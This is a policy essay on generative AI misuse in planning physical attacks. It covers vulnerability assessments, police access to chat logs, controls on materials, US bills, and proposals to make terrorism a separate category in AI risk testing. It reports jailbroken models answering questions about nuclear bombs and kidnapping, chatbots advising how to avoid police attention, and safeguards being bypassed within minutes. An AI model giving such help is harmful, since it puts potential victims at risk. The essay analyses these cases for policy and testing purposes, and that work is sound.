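In the podcast episode *GenAI Misuse for Physical Threat Planning*, CIS's analysts recommend "continuous vulnerability assessments". Sites and AI models both change, so an old assessment can miss new weaknesses. But assessments only help if someone acts on the findings. In 2025 GAO sent investigators carrying a prohibited weapon into 30 medical facilities of the Department of Veterans Affairs, and staff missed it every time, even though the department's own risk assessments had already identified related weaknesses. If staff normally caught one weapon in ten, they would have missed all 30 only about 4% of the time.

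Twenty-eight of the 30 facilities had no metal detector, because the department doesn't require one. A hospital may have good reasons for not having one, since screening costs money and makes patients wait. But it should then record the weakness as an accepted risk instead of reassessing it every year, which would add only paperwork.

### What a chatbot reveals about a site

The analysts also suggest that organisations use generative AI to find out what an attacker could learn about their sites. In practice, a member of staff could ask several platforms ordinary questions about the site, with no need for a jailbreak, then trace the answers to their public sources and repeat the exercise every few months.

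A check that finds nothing would prove little, because answers vary and a persistent attacker would get more. Staff would have to keep confidential plans out of their prompts, since the AI company may store what they enter. Nobody seems to have measured whether such checks prevent attacks, and attacks on any one site are so rare that a trial would be hard to run. The checks will probably find something, though. In the Nebraska study of maps and public data, even low-skill users learned a facility's basic characteristics from free satellite images.

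The operator can then remove details that nobody needs. In testimony about the Department of Defense, GAO warned that scattered digital traces can add up to a profile that reveals sensitive or even classified information. Chatbots are good at combining such traces. Removing details may not help much, though, because other websites may have copies, and a model that learned a detail in training may keep it until the company replaces the model.

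Removing information can also harm the people who use it. People who live near a chemical plant have an interest in knowing what it stores, and journalists use inspection reports to find out whether a company is neglecting safety. Visitors with disabilities need to know where the accessible entrances are. It is sensible for operators to check whether anyone outside the organisation uses the information before removing it. By that test, they would usually remove an equipment diagram attached to an expired tender but keep a map of entrances.

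Police officers have a similar problem. The Center for Internet Security (2025), working with two law enforcement associations, warned that drug traffickers and smugglers use technical surveillance in ways that endanger officers and expose investigations. It called this an "existential threat" to US law enforcement, which is surely too strong. Officers still have a good case for removing their home addresses from public databases, but a much weaker one for removing their names and disciplinary records, which the public needs to hold them to account.

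### Asking for chat records

Police can't watch private chatbot conversations as they might a public forum, so they depend on reports from the company or on records they obtain later. In the United States, they generally need a warrant to read private messages, which requires showing a judge probable cause to believe the messages contain evidence of a crime.

Chat records have already helped investigators. The FBI cited them in the Palm Springs case, and Florida prosecutors had reviewed the accused student's ChatGPT logs before the state opened its criminal investigation of OpenAI, according to the newsletter Control Plane's *The DHS Introduces House Members to Jailbroken AI* (2026). In both cases, investigators sought the records after an attack. Such records can help establish intent or identify an accomplice, but there is little evidence yet that they help police prevent violence.

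Investigators also have to think to ask about chatbot use. The official guidance that CIS recommends, *Violent Extremists' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, dates from May 2024, and the intelligence office that published it has archived the web page. The guidance covers training and investigations, but some of its advice is about spotting altered video from irregular blinking or misplaced shadows. Such clues go out of date as the software improves, and they don't help an officer interpret a long chatbot conversation.

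The law is also unsettled. The California judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, users will lose the Act's limits on disclosure, and police will lose its procedure for making a provider keep records while they seek a warrant. Congress could settle this by amending the Act.

A chat history can contain someone's medical worries, marital problems and debts. A warrant limited to certain dates and subjects exposes less of this information. A request for every user who asked about a particular power station would be far more intrusive, because most of those users would be engineers, students or neighbours. If the suspect ran an open-weight model on his own computer, police must find the device.

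### Barriers outside the chatbot

Someone with a good plan still has to obtain materials, prepare and reach the target. Control Plane points out that even if a chatbot explains how to build a bomb, gathering the materials and putting it together is "another thing entirely". The barriers are highest for weapons of mass destruction. GNET notes that making them requires controlled substances and suitably equipped facilities, and that people who handle hazardous materials normally do so in places with physical protection.

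Conventional weapons are also controlled, though less strictly. EU law, for example, restricts the public's access to some ingredients for explosives and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases.

In an invented example, 60 people are planning attacks that require a restricted material. Of these, 30 use a popular AI platform, 20 use open-weight models and 10 use no AI. If the platform improves its safeguards enough to stop half its users, it stops 15 people, or fewer if some switch to another model. A sales control that stops half of all buyers stops 30, and they can't avoid it by switching models. Any control that applies to everyone who needs the material has the same advantage, but it doesn't affect attackers who need nothing restricted, such as someone who uses a kitchen knife.

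AI could still weaken some physical controls. Both platforms in GAO's bomb scenario suggested ways to avoid police attention, ABC News reported. A seller who relies on a hunch about a customer might miss someone coached in this way. A licence requirement depends less on the seller's judgement, so it should be more reliable, but it also inconveniences legitimate buyers, such as farmers and hobbyists, who would have to apply.

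CIS recommends that event organisers follow the standards of the Nationwide Suspicious Activity Reporting Initiative, and that venue staff, transport workers and volunteers learn the official warning signs that someone is preparing for violence. But people may not act on what they notice. In 25 of 26 Veterans Affairs tests, staff did not confront an investigator who was openly drinking from a bottle labelled "vodka". GAO didn't compare trained with untrained staff, so training might still help. More reporting also means more mistakes, and a tourist photographing a bridge could end up in a police file. Reports about specific behaviour are fairer than reports about people who seem out of place.

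Security at the site may move an attack instead of preventing it. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) says attackers have increasingly struck outside the secured perimeters of major events, or in the months before them. Security is also expensive. The US government set aside more than $1 billion for the 2026 World Cup, according to CIS, and an ordinary shopping street will never get that kind of protection.

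### What Congress has done

The main bill on terrorists' use of chatbots is the *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025). It would require DHS to send Congress an annual assessment of the threat for six years, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence. DHS would also have to publish the unclassified part and exchange information with fusion centers, where state, local and federal agencies share intelligence about threats.

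The bill doesn't closely match the problem CIS described. Each assessment must cover incidents in which terrorists used AI to spread propaganda, recruit, or develop or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The list omits conventional attacks, although it is a minimum and DHS could add them. The analysis of incidents also covers only the previous calendar year. If the bill became law in 2027, DHS would have no duty to analyse the Las Vegas or Palm Springs bombings of 2025. Adding the planning of conventional attacks to the list would take a few words and make the assessments much more useful.

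The bill has met little opposition so far. A House committee approved it 21–0, and the full House passed it by voice vote on 19 November 2025, according to LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act*. It then went to the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Senators Rick Scott and Cynthia Lummis introduced a Senate version on 11 June 2026, which went to the same committee. LegiScan showed no further action on either bill as of September. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January.

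August Pfluger, the Texas Republican who chairs the House counterterrorism subcommittee, has also asked for a study, in a letter to GAO dated 17 March 2026 (Pfluger, 2026). He asked GAO to examine how AI has changed extremists' ability to conduct terrorism, how it has changed the work of federal police and intelligence agencies, and how those agencies work with technology companies. Evidence is scarcest on the first question, which concerns uplift. GAO's covert test was part of a separate audit, which Senator Maggie Hassan requested and which began about three months before Pfluger's letter. GAO doesn't appear to have published an answer to his questions.

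On 22 April DHS held a closed-door demonstration of jailbroken AI for House members. NCITE, the DHS-funded centre behind the Nebraska study, organised it. Control Plane quotes three alarmed Republicans. Gabe Evans said models without safeguards had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb, and Andrew Garbarino said one had responded in under three seconds when asked about kidnapping a member of Congress.

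The demonstration is weak evidence of danger, though it seems to have convinced its audience. Chatbots answer almost everything within seconds, and a politician can't tell from a few paragraphs whether nuclear advice is correct. Evans's description also suggests that the presenters used models with their safeguards removed. If so, members saw a different problem from the one in the CIS report, which concerned platforms that companies can still fix.

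Other proposals go further than assessments. A bipartisan bill introduced in July would let DHS order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. A chatbot that helped plan one shooting probably wouldn't qualify. Pfluger introduced a bill in September that would have DHS run prize competitions for AI that is more transparent and resistant to attack, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Pfluger Introduces Bill to Make AI More Transparent and Attack-Resistant* (2026). The prizes could pay for better safeguards but wouldn't oblige companies to use them.

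In October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported. Of these proposals, this one could matter most for conventional attacks, because victims could sue over the harm done whether or not a regulator had classed the risk as catastrophic. Plaintiffs would presumably still have to show that the chatbot contributed to the attack, which is hard.

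Prospects for any of these are uncertain. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (September 2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president opposed regulation. The next steps will partly depend on Hassan, who becomes chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January. Mascaro reported that she has promised to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks. A new version of the assessment bill would probably come to her committee.

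### Should terrorism be its own category?

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to create a voluntary system for reviewing AI models before release, and a classified process for testing their most advanced cyber capabilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models by agreement with their developers, focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Counterterrorism specialists complain that this leaves out the most common kinds of terrorist attack, so a model could pass all these tests and still help someone plan a shooting.

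Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, finds that the main risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also don't treat terrorism as a separate risk, although OpenAI's mentions terrorists as people who might seek weapons of mass destruction. The table compares official measures.

| Measure | Risks it names | Is terrorism a separate category? | Can it bind AI developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
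| US testing agreements | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical | No | No, voluntary |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber, loss of control, harmful manipulation | No | Yes, the EU AI Office can demand access to models and impose large fines |
| UK AI Security Institute's testing | Includes criminal misuse | No | No real enforcement power |
| UN guide on AI and violent extremism | Extremist misuse of AI | Yes | No, voluntary advice to practitioners |

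The UN guide comes closest in subject, but is written for people who work to prevent extremism and places no duties on developers. The EU has the strongest powers but doesn't apply them to terrorism as a distinct AI risk. Its rule that platforms must remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order covers what people publish, so it wouldn't stop a chatbot from privately answering a question. Britain's category of criminal misuse arguably fits CIS's findings best, because it can include an attack whatever the motive.

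The best argument for a separate category is that companies improve the safeguards that somebody measures. Safeguards against biological and chemical misuse have become much harder to bypass, but testers could still defeat other safeguards in about ten minutes. Independent testing on terrorism has been occasional. Heath counts two earlier academic exercises, with 2,250 and 3,840 requests, and neither became a regular test. Without repeated tests using the same method, nobody can tell whether platforms are improving.

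Heath also wants terrorism specialists to test models regularly, and companies and governments to share jailbreaks and signs of misuse through a common channel. An article in War on the Rocks also argues for sharing more threat intelligence with AI developers. Sharing a description of a jailbreak needn't identify any user, which makes it much less intrusive than sharing chat logs.

Heath has some interest in the outcome. He runs a company that turns AI testing into governance advice, and he tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic. He suggests basing the channel at the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry-backed body, and his article appeared on GNET, which GIFCT (2025) describes as its academic wing. These ties don't make his account of what the frameworks contain wrong, and anyone can check it.

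One objection is that terrorism already overlaps with the existing categories, and that testers with limited time should focus on weapons that could kill thousands. Sceptics add that terrorists' use of AI remains experimental and that others overstate the danger. If they are right, a new category might bring little benefit for the effort. But the effort looks modest, since Tech Against Terrorism paid for its own test of 27 models, and a government could run something similar without abandoning its work on biology.

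Defining terrorism is harder because the definition depends on motive. A school shooter with a personal grudge and a terrorist with a manifesto may ask a chatbot the same questions, and a test of how models respond to terrorists could overlook the shooter. Governments also disagree about who is an extremist, so a company told to block extremism might start refusing requests from journalists, historians and political dissidents.

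A category for planning violent attacks, whatever the motive, would avoid most of this difficulty. It would cover all four subjects CIS tested, except border crossings that involve no violence, and testers could judge a model by the help it gives without deciding whether the user counts as a terrorist. The tests should also include legitimate questions from people such as engineers and event planners, and count refusals to answer them as failures.
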